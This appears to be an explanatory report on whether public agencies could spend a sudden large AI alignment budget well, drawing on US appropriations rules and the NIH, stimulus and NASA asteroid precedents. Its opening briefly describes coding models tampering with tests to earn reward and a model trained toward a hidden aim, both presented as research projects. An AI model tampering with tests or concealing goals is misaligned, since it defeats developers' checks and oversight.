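# Could public agencies spend a sudden large budget for AI alignment research well?

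## What must an agency have before it can spend research money well?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to detect when they do not. Companies, universities, nonprofit groups and a few government institutes do this work. Developers often reward a coding model when its program passes automatic tests, and the model may learn to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. In a typical project on this problem, a research team can build tasks in which such cheating is possible and easy to spot, train copies of a model under different reward schemes, and count how often each copy cheats on new tasks. In another typical project, one team trains a model to pursue a hidden aim, and a second team that does not know the aim tries to discover it by questioning the model, searching its training data and examining its internal computations.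 Neither project tests whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which is a question about capability. A model that does exactly what its user intends may still be dangerous in that way.

A legislature can vote money for alignment research within weeks if an incident or a warning alarms it. Building a good research program takes longer, because officials have to decide what to pay for, researchers have to write proposals, and somebody competent has to choose among them. Such a vote has become easier to imagine in the United States. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, and House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, meant partly as a rapid-response body for AI failures, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But divided government makes the scope and timing of any AI laws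 uncertain, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Four public bodies could plausibly receive the money. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models and helps industry develop voluntary standards. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), studies the risks of advanced AI with its own staff and also makes grants for alignment research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) funds research across the sciences, mostly in universities and mostly through grants that outside experts review. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), part of the US Defense Department, hires technical experts for limited terms to design and run programs that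 outside teams carry out. NASA offers a precedent for a sudden increase in funding. The budget of its program to find asteroids and comets near Earth's orbit grew tenfold between fiscal years 2009 and 2014, and auditors examined the program's management in 2014 and 2025.

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI on 3 June 2025 (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The probable reason is President Trump's executive order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", reported in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.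 CAISI here means the center under either of its later names.

### From a vote in Congress to a finished project

Congress usually begins funding work such as alignment research at American universities by passing an authorization, which *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) defines as any statutory provision that gives the government authority to act. An authorization may create a program and suggest a sum for it, but it provides no money. CAISI is at this stage. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the center into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Passing the bill would not by itself give CAISI more money to spend.

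Authorizing bills can take years, but Congress can appropriate money without waiting for one. House and Senate rules, not the Constitution, call for authorization before appropriation. Saturno cites the view of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, that an enacted appropriation "in effect, carries its own authorization".

An appropriation gives an agency budget authority, which is permission to make commitments that the Treasury must then honor. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2022) describes a yearly cycle that begins with the president's request in early February, for a fiscal year that starts on 1 October. Even if Congress acts on time, a regular appropriation therefore comes about eight months after the request, and if Congress is late, a continuing resolution provides only temporary funding. After an AI incident, Congress would more likely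 pass a supplemental appropriation, which it uses during the year for natural disasters and urgent military operations.

A regular appropriation for all three American candidates would need two subcommittees to act. Each of the twelve appropriations subcommittees writes one regular bill. The commerce, justice and science bill funds NIST, NSF and NASA, while the defense bill funds DARPA. In the commerce bill, a new alignment fund would have to compete with weather satellites, federal prisons and missions to the Moon within a total of about $81 billion, the sum for fiscal year 2027 in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

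The White House Office of Management and Budget then apportions the money, dividing it by time period, activity or project. According to the US Geological Survey's budget glossary, this is meant to keep agencies from running out and asking for more. An agency may not commit more than its apportionment (GAO, *A Glossary of Terms Used in the Federal Budget Process*, 2005). The agency then draws up a spending plan within that limit, dividing the money among staff, computing, its own research and outside awards. Appropriations committees often attach guidance in written reports. This guidance is not normally legally binding, but Saturno and Lynch observe that agencies tend to follow it.

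Decisions about research begin only at this stage. A program manager, the official who runs a funding call and oversees the resulting awards, must decide which questions the call covers, who may apply, how large the awards are and how reviewers should judge proposals. Researchers then need time to form teams and write proposals. Outside experts assess the proposals (peer review), the program manager recommends awards, and grants or contracts staff check budgets and terms.

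Most of the extra work a larger appropriation creates is in writing and reviewing proposals. If an agency gave out $100 million in awards of $500,000 each, it would make 200 awards. If one proposal in five succeeded, researchers would have to write 1,000 of them, and with three reviewers per proposal the agency would need 3,000 reviews. In a small field, many of the best reviewers will also be applicants, and the agency has to keep them from reviewing their rivals' proposals. Awards of $5 million would cut the paperwork by about nine-tenths, but each decision would put ten times as much money at risk.

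When the agency signs an award, it makes a binding commitment of appropriated money, called an obligation. The payment, or outlay, follows later, often in instalments as the researchers hire people and buy computing time. The legal deadline applies to the obligation. Most annual appropriations traditionally stay open for one fiscal year, although Congress can provide multiyear money or "no year" money, which has no expiry date. After the period ends, the agency cannot make new commitments with the remaining money. Saturno and Lynch add that the agency also may not decline to commit the money during the period, except in limited circumstances.

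These rules give a new program little time. If a supplemental act with one-year money becomes law on 1 March, the agency has seven months to award it. Suppose apportionment and drafting a call take two months, applicants get two, and review takes two. That leaves one month to negotiate and sign 200 awards. A program manager who finds in August that too few proposals deserve support must choose between signing weak awards and losing the money. Congress could avoid this by providing multiyear money or an advance appropriation, GAO's term for money that becomes available one or more fiscal years after the year of the act.

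Oversight continues after an award is signed. The program manager reads progress reports, presses the team when results fail to appear, and sometimes ends a project early. Auditors separately check how the money is spent. In its statement for fiscal year 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained of a lack of accountability for grant funding in many agencies, and its bill requires the inspectors general of the Commerce Department, NASA and NSF to review grants and contracts. An agency that rushed its alignment awards would face overseers already inclined to suspect waste.

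The British path has fewer steps. The Treasury sets departmental budgets for several years at a time in a spending review, Parliament approves the money annually, and each department divides its allocation among its units. AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers can increase its research budget without passing a law about AISI, either by moving money within the department or by asking the Treasury for more between reviews. British departments face spending deadlines too, because they can carry only a limited amount of unspent money into the next year.

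### Ways of paying for research

An agency can do research with its own staff (intramural) or pay outside groups to do it (extramural), and growth in one does not imply growth in the other. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, has published a costed plan for a much larger CAISI that sets contracts and grants at only 10% of the cost of staff and overheads. Under that plan, CAISI would be a bigger testing center but still a minor funder of outside research. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has some experience with extramural funding, having awarded $6 million to Carnegie Mellon University in 2024 for a center on AI testing and evaluation.

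To fund outside research, the agency must also choose a funding instrument, the legal form of the award. This choice affects how much control the agency keeps and which groups are willing to apply.

| Instrument | How it works | Possible use in alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The agency supports a project with a public purpose and leaves the researchers largely free to run it | Open questions in universities and nonprofit groups |
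| Cooperative agreement | The agency supports a project as with a grant, but its staff take a substantial part in the work | Experiments that need government data or test facilities |
| Contract | The agency buys a defined product or service for its own use | A set of tests for hidden aims in models |
| Interagency transfer | One agency pays another for work, or passes on its authority to commit money | Running a competition through an agency with an established grants office |
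| Other transaction | The agency negotiates terms outside many of the ordinary rules, if Congress has given it that power | Companies and small groups that standard federal terms deter |

Interagency transfers offer a way around a missing grants office. GAO defines an allocation as one agency's delegation to another, under legal authority, of its power to commit and pay out money. Separately, the Economy Act lets agencies buy services from each other, and IFP suggests that other agencies could use it to buy evaluations from CAISI. A small body with a large appropriation might also pay NSF or DARPA to run part of the program, where the law allows it. The receiving agency would still need people who understand alignment research well enough to choose what to fund.

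### A mandate, program managers and researchers

A US agency may perform only functions for which it has some form of statutory authority, as Saturno explains, so it first needs a mandate that covers the work. Broad wording can be enough, but the wording also shapes what staff treat as their job. The center's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists evaluations of demonstrable risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and a search for backdoors in adversaries' systems. A project on hidden triggers in a Chinese model fits that list easily, but one on why an American model learns to cheat during training fits only a general phrase about collaborative research with industry. Pending legislation might not help much, since the frontier-safety bills that Crowell & Moring describe deal mainly with audits, incident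 reports, testing and powers to halt dangerous systems. Still, this is the quickest of the three requirements to meet, because an appropriation can carry its own authority and Congress could fill the gap with a sentence in the act that provides the money.

Program managers are harder to recruit. NSF calls them program officers, and at either kind of agency the good ones know a field well enough to tell an odd but promising idea from one that is merely fashionable. They also need the standing to turn down a well-connected applicant. An agency can have money for awards and still lack such people, particularly if the act makes no provision for salaries. CAISI, for example, has an allocation of $10 million a year and in early November 2026 had no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). A research fund of $100 million would be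 ten times its annual allocation. Agencies can borrow staff from universities and from one another. IFP lists such loans among the stopgaps open to CAISI, but judges these stopgaps too piecemeal even for a modest version of the center.

An agency also needs researchers to fund. The researcher pipeline is the route by which people enter a field, from training and first projects to leading a group, and it determines how many fundable proposals an agency will see. A fundable proposal is one that reviewers judge relevant and good enough to support, whether or not money is available. There seem to be enough open questions to work on. For example, IFP thinks CAISI could add many more staff to work on tests for backdoors and for resistance to attack before returns diminished. People who can turn a question into a sound project are scarcer. Some can move from neighboring fields within months, while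 a new doctoral student will need years, and AI companies compete to hire both.

Together these limits set an agency's absorptive capacity, the amount of new money it can turn into sound, relevant and properly overseen research within a given time. As a first approximation, the tightest limit determines this capacity. If an agency's staff can manage $80 million a year in awards but the field can supply only $30 million worth of good proposals, the agency's capacity is about $30 million, and hiring more staff to process awards will not raise it. This slightly underestimates capacity, because a skilled program manager can find researchers who would never have applied. Capacity also depends heavily on the time allowed, since an agency that could use $30 million well in its first year might use several times as much in its fourth.

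### Five tests of good spending

An agency can spend money well in some senses and badly in others. Five tests cover most of what a legislature should care about.

1. Relevance: does the research bear on whether AI systems do what people intend? The main danger is relabelling, in which applicants present work that they would have done anyway as safety research in order to qualify for new money.
2. Quality of the last award funded. An average over the whole program hides the effect of extra money, which pays for the proposals nearest the cutoff.
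3. Oversight: does someone competent follow each project, and act when it goes wrong?
4. Timeliness: do results arrive while they can still influence how developers build and test AI systems?
5. Would the work have happened anyway? If a company or a foundation would have paid for the same study, the public money has bought little.

The second test is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose reviewers sort 300 proposals into 60 strong, 90 sound and 150 weak. An agency with money for 50 awards can fund only strong proposals, but one with money for 200 would fund all the strong and sound proposals and 50 weak ones. A quarter of its budget would then buy poor research, even though the rest of the portfolio would look respectable in an annual report.

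Meeting one test can also make another harder to meet. A fast call favors groups that already have a proposal ready, and those are often the groups whose work would have gone ahead without the new money. Close oversight takes up the time of the same few program managers who have to prepare the next call. The obligation rate, the share of money an agency has committed by the deadline, measures only timeliness, and only weakly, because an agency can sign its last award on 30 September before any experiment has begun. Committees may still be tempted to treat it as the measure of success because it is easy to count. The hardest test to apply is whether the work would have happened anyway, since nobody observes what the funded researchers would otherwise have done. The best available evidence is usually indirect, such as what happened to good proposals that narrowly missed the cutoff.

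## What happened when other research budgets rose suddenly?

American research budgets have jumped several times since the 1950s, and economists have tried to work out what the money bought. Most research spending pays people, so Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, treats spending (E) as the number of researchers (N) times their average pay (w), or E = N × w. If Congress raises spending but the number of researchers cannot change for some years, their pay rises instead.

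Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers who cost $200,000 a year each, or $200 million in total, and a government adds $50 million a year. If nobody new can enter, the same 1,000 people cost $250,000 each and do no more research. If the number of researchers grows by 1% for every 1% rise in pay, which economists call an elasticity of supply of 1, the field reaches about 1,118 people at about $224,000 each, and a little over half of the new money pays for the additional researchers.

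Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared the pay of US scientists and engineers with changes in federal spending on research and development (R&D), using wage data from the Current Population Survey, a government survey of households. According to Romer, Goolsbee estimated that the 11% growth in federal R&D spending as a share of the economy during the defense build-up of 1980 to 1984 raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what R&D policy achieves may be 30 to 50% too high. If so, a program credited with $100 million worth of research bought only $67 million to $77 million worth. He also found that firms without federal money had to pay the higher wages too.

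The pattern across occupations supports him. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that in his data, from 1968 to 1994, mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defense work, got no such raise. But the build-up of the early 1980s also included purchases of aircraft and missiles, whose makers also needed aeronautical engineers, so research money may not explain the whole increase.

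The usual reply is that the supply of researchers does grow, given time. Romer's own figures offer some support for this. American universities awarded about 12,500 doctorates in the natural sciences and engineering in 1986 and about 19,000 in 1995, and foreign students accounted for some 4,500 of the extra 6,500. Noll (2003), in *Federal R&D in the Antiterrorist Era*, was less hopeful, because training takes years and universities had too few places. In the 1990s, about 50% more undergraduates wanted to major in science and engineering than universities could take.

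People can also move in from adjoining fields, which is much quicker. This doesn't increase the total number of scientists, and Noll argues that when researchers are fully employed, federal money mainly changes which research they do. For a legislature worried about AI, that could be enough. If a machine-learning researcher stops improving advertisements and starts studying why models cheat, alignment gains a researcher. Goolsbee's estimates are for whole occupations, so they may make the outlook for a small field with large neighbors seem worse than it is. Money can also buy equipment. Romer gave this little weight because equipment made up only 5 to 7% of university research spending, but alignment experiments can need a lot of computing.

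New money may also replace old money. Romer cites Scott Wallsten's study of federal research grants to small firms, which found little or no net increase in the firms' research spending. A related problem is that firms may relabel other spending as research. US tax authorities rejected 20% to 30% of the spending that firms claimed under the R&D tax credit each year.

### The doubling of the NIH budget

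The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, rose from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, an increase of 76% after adjusting for general inflation. According to *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009), supporters in Congress had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Growth then slowed to 3% in 2004 and 2.2% in 2005, and the budget stayed flat for the next two years, so by 2007 it bought 6.6% less than in 2004.

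Freeman and Van Reenen follow what happened to new proposals for the R01, NIH's standard grant to a scientist who leads a research team.

| New R01 proposals | 1997 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 14,814 | 18,738 | 22,150 |
| Awards | 3,476 | 4,526 | 3,612 |
| Success rate | 23.5% | 24.2% | 16.3% |
| Success rate on first submission | 18.7% | 17.0% | 7.9% |
| Average award | $217,348 | $345,426 | $359,911 |

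Between 1997 and 2003, the number of awards grew by 30% and the average award by 59%, so more of the extra money went into bigger grants than into additional ones. This is consistent with Goolsbee's argument but doesn't prove it, since a bigger grant may pay for more assistants as well as higher salaries.

The success rate for NIH proposals held steady while the agency's budget was growing. From 2003 to 2006 NIH cut new awards by a fifth, yet researchers sent in 18% more proposals. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a model in which each researcher wants one grant and may submit up to two proposals. When awards become scarcer, some able researchers who would have sent one proposal send two, because losing a grant could close their laboratory. They then spend more time on applications and have less time to review other people's proposals.

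Young scientists suffered much of the damage. During the doubling, laboratories hired many more postdocs (researchers with recent doctorates who work in a senior scientist's team), a large share of them from abroad. They began looking for permanent posts just as the funding stopped growing. Even NIH's own laboratories lost 9% of their principal investigators, the scientists who lead research groups.

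Freeman and Van Reenen trace the trouble to adjustment costs, the disruption that comes with hiring people and setting up laboratories. They borrow a standard model of business investment:

researchers this year = new entrants + (1 − δ) × researchers last year,

where δ is the share who leave each year. Take a field of 1,000 people in which 5% leave annually, so that 50 entrants keep it level. To reach 1,500 in two years it must take in about 300 people in the first year and slightly more in the second. After that it needs only 75 a year. Three-quarters of the places for newcomers disappear even though nobody has cut the field's budget. If the field grows over ten years instead, it takes in between 100 and about 123 people a year, and the later drop to 75 is much gentler.

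They also assume that disruption grows faster than the size of the change, so that opening five laboratories at once causes more than five times the disruption of opening one. If disruption rises with the square of annual growth, adding 500 researchers over ten years causes one-fifth as much as adding them over two. The argument is persuasive, but it leaves out the harm from delay. If AI companies will settle on their training methods within three or four years, research that arrives in the eighth year will have lost much of its value, and a legislature could reasonably accept some waste to get it sooner.

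The doubling's effect on science is hard to establish. Freeman and Van Reenen cite evidence that biomedical publications from US laboratories kept growing at a steady rate after 1999. They also cite Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren's comparison of scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000. Winning made only a small difference to how much they published, although it helped younger scientists more. Most biomedical scientists believe the doubling sped up discovery, and they could be right, since publication counts don't measure quality and nobody knows what would have happened without the money.

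### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

Weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to news offices and two US senators, and five people died. The research money that followed is a closer parallel to a possible alignment fund than the NIH doubling is, because Congress and the president were reacting to a threat. Noll puts federal R&D against terrorism at about $900 million in fiscal year 2001 and $1.5 billion in 2002. President Bush asked for $2.4 billion for 2003, including $1.75 billion for bioterrorism research at NIH.

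Noll wrote before Congress had acted on that request, so his figures show how fast funding was set to grow, but not what it produced. He was also unimpressed by the amount. The $2.4 billion included work on anthrax and airline security that agencies had been doing for years. He estimated the net increase since 2001 at no more than $1.5 billion, and the whole request was about 2% of federal R&D. The NIH part equaled roughly 6% of an NIH budget that was already near the end of its doubling, so NIH could presumably rely on its existing reviewers and grants staff.

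Noll argued that someone choosing a career in 1950 could plausibly count on the Cold War to keep research jobs open for decades. He doubted that young people in 2002 would have the same confidence in the campaign against terrorism, and he thought few would retrain for what might be a passing priority. Researchers would have the same doubt about an alignment fund approved after a single incident, particularly if the money came for one year.

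### New calls and waiting proposals in the 2009 stimulus

President Obama signed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act on 17 February 2009, during a deep recession. It gave NIH $10.4 billion and NSF $3 billion, and both agencies had to commit most of it quickly. Their approaches differed enough to allow a rough comparison.

In 2009, NIH created a new stimulus award, the Challenge Grant, and first planned to spend at least $200 million on 200 or more of these grants. Applications were due by 27 April. NIH received about 21,000, and reviewers had half the usual time to assess them, according to the NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Challenge Grant Applications Challenge CSR* (2009). In a normal round, the center used about 8,000 reviewers for 16,000 applications. NIH (2009) expected to need 28,000 reviewers that summer for about 40,000 applications, including those for its other stimulus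 grants.

NIH found more money for the Challenge Grants and eventually made 892 awards worth $429 million, according to its final accounts. Only about 4% of applications succeeded. With three reviewers for each application, the agency needed roughly 70 reviews for every award. If each application took its author just one week, the unsuccessful ones took about 400 working years to write, although some applicants surely reused the material elsewhere. NIH had an easier time with its Grand Opportunity grants, which averaged about $1.7 million. It funded 382 of some 2,500 applications, awarding nearly 50% more money than it did through the Challenge Grants while reviewing about an eighth as many proposals.

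The deadline affected the choice of research as well as the paperwork. In The Rheumatologist, a Dr. Carter recalled discouraging clinical trials in one call for stimulus proposals, because 18 months can pass before a trial enrolls its first patient.

Besides issuing new calls, NIH made 4,497 awards, worth $1.73 billion, to applications that reviewers had already assessed but that it had lacked the money to fund. In fiscal year 2009, when time was shortest, it made 3,869 awards to these earlier applications and 1,431 through the new calls. NIH spent a further $1.93 billion on supplements to existing grants.

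One month after the act became law, NSF told university presidents in *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009* (2009) that it would use most of its $2 billion for research grants on proposals "already in house". Reviewers had not yet seen all of these proposals. The computing directorate alone had about 4,000 under review at the time, according to NSF (2009). NSF also allowed its program officers to reverse recent rejections if reviewers had liked a proposal and only money had been lacking, but just 318 of the 4,599 research awards made by the end of September went to proposals that NSF had previously declined. So NSF benefited mainly from having many proposals waiting and a review process already under way, and much less from reviews it had already finished.

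The money became available for awards in May, and by 30 September NSF had committed 80% of the $3 billion, according to NSF's *American Recovery and Reinvestment Act of 2009*, a chapter in its budget request for fiscal year 2011. NSF received 45,228 proposals that year, slightly more than the recent average of about 43,000, and the share it funded rose from 25% to 32%. Most of the uncommitted money belonged to programs that needed new calls for proposals, including $200 million for research instruments and $200 million for renovating laboratories. Comparing these programs with the rest is imperfect because instruments and buildings take longer to plan than ordinary projects, but NSF ran both under the same law and over the same months.

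Funding more proposals did not necessarily mean accepting weak ones. Freeman and Van Reenen report that in 2006 NSF turned down highly rated proposals asking for $2 billion in total, about as much as it later received for research grants under the stimulus. NSF and NIH counted awards, investigators and jobs, but their accounts don't compare the results of stimulus projects with those of ordinary ones.

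NSF officials also feared that a wave of renewal requests in 2012 would push the success rate down, because about 40% of the agency's awards last three years. They gave more four-year and five-year awards, which raised the average length from about 2.5 years to 2.9. They also used more of the regular budget to pay for whole projects in advance, which left more of later budgets for new awards. The White House budget office then told agencies to speed up stimulus spending, which complicated this plan. According to ARCUS, NSF moved to limit spending under its stimulus-funded cooperative agreements so that projects would finish by 30 September 2013. A five-year award signed in the summer of 2009 would otherwise have run into 2014.

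On a smaller scale, CAISI's parent agency, NIST, used stimulus money to set up a new program of research grants in six areas, from energy to cybersecurity (NIST 2009). It announced the program in June and required proposals by 13 July. An agency can evidently open a call that fast, but researchers who didn't already have a proposal would have had little time to write a good one.

### What carries over to a small field

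NIH's budget grew quickly and then suddenly stopped growing, so it is hard to tell how much harm the fast growth did by itself. The halt seems to have done more harm, because success rates held up through five years of rapid growth and fell only afterward. There is stronger evidence that having proposals already waiting helps, since both agencies used them to commit large sums within months.

An alignment fund would start from a much smaller base. NIH's budget grew by about 14% a year during its doubling, and the stimulus raised NSF's by half in one year, whereas a $100 million fund would be far larger than CAISI's present budget. The tenfold growth of NASA's asteroid program is closer in proportion. NSF could also choose from tens of thousands of proposals from established disciplines, while an agency new to alignment research would have few or no proposals waiting.

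The AI alignment field, with a few hundred or a few thousand people, can multiply in size by attracting a tiny fraction of machine learning researchers, whereas biomedicine in 1998 had no larger neighboring field to draw on. But most newcomers would need guidance from the same few experts sought by agencies as reviewers and by AI companies as employees. NIH could call on 20,000 extra reviewers in a single summer because it had funded biomedical research for decades.

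## What happened when NASA's asteroid budget grew tenfold?

NASA's program for near-Earth objects (NEOs), the asteroids and comets whose orbits pass near Earth's, was already finding thousands of them before its budget rose. Scientists at a 1992 NASA workshop concluded that objects more than 1 kilometer across posed the greatest danger and that a thorough survey could find most of them within a decade. The House science committee asked NASA for such a survey in 1994, and in 1998 NASA opened a program office to coordinate the work. From fiscal year 2002 to 2009 the program received only about $4 million a year, which supported fewer than 20 separate efforts, according to an audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General, *NASA's Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014).

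The program executive ran all this and was the program's only employee at NASA headquarters. Two small groups elsewhere handled the data. The Minor Planet Center in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a staff of six in 2014 and collected sightings from professional and amateur astronomers around the world. Another six people worked in an office at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which the California Institute of Technology operates for NASA. Universities ran most of the telescopes.

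When an observatory spots a moving point of light, it reports the position to the Minor Planet Center, where software compares it with known orbits. If the object is new, the center publishes a rough orbit so other observatories can look for it, and each further sighting narrows the range of possible paths. If the object might hit Earth, the JPL office calculates the chance of a collision over the next century. In the early morning of 1 January 2014, a team in Arizona found an asteroid 2 to 3 meters across. The center and the JPL office each worked out its orbit and correctly predicted that it would enter the atmosphere that day, most likely off West Africa at about nine in the evening, Eastern time.

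These methods of finding asteroids already worked, so the program could spend extra money on more telescope time, better cameras and faster data processing.

### A goal that NASA could count toward

By July 2014 astronomers had found 862 objects about a kilometer or more across, which NASA believed to be about 95% of the total. Congress had already set a harder goal in 2005, when it told NASA to find 90% of all NEOs at least 140 meters across by 2020. NASA estimated that an object of that size would release about 150 megatons of energy, enough to devastate a region, and that one strikes about every 5,000 years. Objects larger than a kilometer strike about once in a million years.

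Dreier (2019) recounts in *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* that the 2005 law authorized the new goal but Congress specified no funding for it, so the search continued for about five years on less than NASA headquarters spent on employee travel. Dreier works for The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration and wanted a larger budget, but the auditors give similar figures.

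Congress also asked for a study of the options, and NASA paid for it (National Academies' *Report examines options for detecting and countering near earth objects* (2010)). The report, the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), describes what NASA could do with $10 million, $50 million or $250 million a year. With $10 million, the study committee would have spent $4 million on telescope surveys and follow-up observations, $2.5 million on radar at Arecibo in Puerto Rico and $1.5 million on radar at Goldstone in California, leaving $2 million for other work. Spaceflight Now reported that $50 million a year would pay for an observation campaign with a ground-based telescope, and that $250 million would pay for a spacecraft to find near-Earth objects or for missions to test ways of deflecting them.

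The committee judged that NASA lacked the resources to meet the 2020 deadline but could reach the goal by 2030. A space telescope would probably finish soonest. Large telescopes on the ground would be cheaper, last far longer and carry no risk of a failed launch, as the National Research Council pointed out. Michael A'Hearn, who worked on the study, told Spaceflight Now that the choice between them was "a question of political will". Before most of the money arrived, the committee had therefore given Congress a list of what the country would get at each level of spending, which is unusual.

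### Why the budget rose

Dreier compiled the program's budgets from NASA's annual requests and congressional documents. The selected years include two large jumps in the search budget and a later jump when NASA began paying for spacecraft.

| Fiscal year | White House request ($ million) | Actual budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 2011 | 20.8 | 7.8 |
| 2012 | 20.4 | 20.4 |
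| 2013 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 2014 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| 2016 | 50 | 50 |
| 2018 | 50 | 76 |
| 2019 | 150 | 157 |

The auditors put the budget at about $20 million a year from 2011 to 2013. Their 2011 figure matches the request in Dreier's table, but he lists actual funding of only $7.8 million that year. If he is right, the first big increase came in 2012, a year later than the audit suggests, and the program had to absorb it faster, going from $7.8 million to $20.4 million in a single year.

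Dreier argues that plans for sending astronauts into space drove both increases. The White House proposed the first in the same budget request that canceled a program to return astronauts to the Moon. NASA then wanted to prepare for several possible destinations, including asteroids, and justified a larger search partly as a way to find places for astronauts to visit. For fiscal year 2014, it proposed the Asteroid Redirect Mission, in which a robotic spacecraft would move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon for astronauts to explore. NASA asked to double the search budget to find a suitable asteroid. SpacePolicyOnline.com's *NASA IG* (2014) also links the second increase to this mission, but attributes the first, to $20 million, to the goal Congress had set in 2005.

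According to Dreier, the White House had already settled on its $40 million request when a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, injuring more than 1,000 people. He therefore considers the meteor an unlikely explanation for the budget increase. However, Congress considered the request after the explosion, so the meteor may have made it easier to approve.

The asteroid program therefore got most of its new money because it was useful to another program, whereas an alignment fund approved after an incident would be a direct response to danger. The redirect mission changed what the money was for, because it needed an asteroid 7 to 10 meters across, far smaller than those the 2005 law told NASA to find. Better telescopes help with both searches, but a program with two purposes has to divide its money between them, and NASA had no plan for doing so.

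### One official and 64 awards

The NASA Office of Inspector General examined the program between September 2013 and August 2014. In fiscal year 2013, the program executive was responsible for $20.5 million and 64 funding instruments, including grants, purchase orders and contract task orders. He had no staff of his own at headquarters. The ten largest awards accounted for 67% of the budget, and the other 54 averaged about $127,000 each.

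| Recipient of the largest awards | Work | Funding in fiscal year 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Universities Space Research Association | Radar observations at Arecibo (two grants) | $3.5 million |
| JPL | The program's orbit office, navigation research and analysis of space telescope data (three task orders) | $3.1 million |
| University of Hawaii | A second telescope for the Pan-STARRS survey | $1.8 million |
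| University of Arizona | The Catalina Sky Survey | $1.6 million |
| University of Hawaii | ATLAS, a new system to warn of impacts | $1.4 million |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory | The LINEAR survey | $1.2 million |
| Smithsonian Astrophysical Observatory | The Minor Planet Center | $1.2 million |

Most of this money went to institutions that already searched for or tracked asteroids, and ATLAS was the only wholly new system among the ten. This must have made the growth easier to manage, since the program executive knew the recipients and could extend existing work. It also meant he had little need to look for new groups.

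NASA had no overall plan for the larger program. The program executive told the auditors that his main aim was to find as many asteroids as possible as quickly as possible, but NASA had no measure of how well the program was doing that. Managers could not say how much money the program needed or when it would reach the goal Congress had set. They also could not explain how some projects they supported, such as an experimental radar array at Kennedy Space Center, would help. In fiscal year 2014 the program even began contributing to an expedition that collects meteorites in Antarctica.

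One official, the program executive, took part in every stage of an award. He checked that proposals met the terms of the call, chose the reviewers, considered their advice and recommended which proposals to fund. The director of NASA's Planetary Science Division made the selections, and a service center usually issued the awards, but the program executive said that both had always followed his recommendations. He then monitored the projects, reviewed their annual reports and approved further funding.

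Federal standards call for agencies to divide such duties among several people, because someone who both chooses and checks an award can hide a mistake or a favor. The auditors found no instance of fraud or error arising from the arrangement. They supported their warning with a study of 1,843 fraud cases, in which missing controls had contributed to 37.8%. Because the study covered only cases where fraud had occurred, it can't be used to estimate how often an arrangement like NASA's leads to fraud, and it is little help in judging how much risk the program faced.

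A more likely problem was that nobody was in a position to question a doubtful decision. In July 2013 the program executive awarded $6.5 million over five years to LINEAR, a survey that had found a large share of the kilometer-sized asteroids. Its results had since declined steeply, and it had retired its main telescope, which was becoming less effective at finding smaller objects. The program executive said the money would also help test a new telescope designed by DARPA, but that telescope was due to move to Australia in 2015, and NASA had no agreement to use it there. The tests might still have taught NASA something, but the auditors could not tell what the program would gain in later years.

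Anyone could have seen LINEAR's decline, because the Minor Planet Center records which observatory reports each sighting. This countable measure of success made a bad award easier to notice, but someone still had to check the figures before NASA signed it.

The auditors also thought NASA should have used contracts instead of grants for three awards. Two were for work at Arecibo, worth more than $10 million and more than $6 million, and the third was $5 million for ATLAS. Most of the money in these awards paid for building, running or maintaining facilities rather than for research, and contracts would have let NASA demand particular results. When asked about this, the program executive cited the difficulty of the formal contracting process for someone without support staff.

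The legal position was less clear than the auditors' conclusion suggests. NASA's procurement office and lawyers at one of its research centers had advised the program executive to use a contract for Arecibo. But lawyers at headquarters told him that he could keep the grant and that changing it would be "unnecessary and counterproductive", partly because NSF, the observatory's main funder, also used a grant. The auditors replied that NSF used a cooperative agreement, but that is closer to a grant than to a contract, so their correction does not settle the question. An official with a legal assistant could have resolved the conflicting advice, or at least recorded why he had followed one side.

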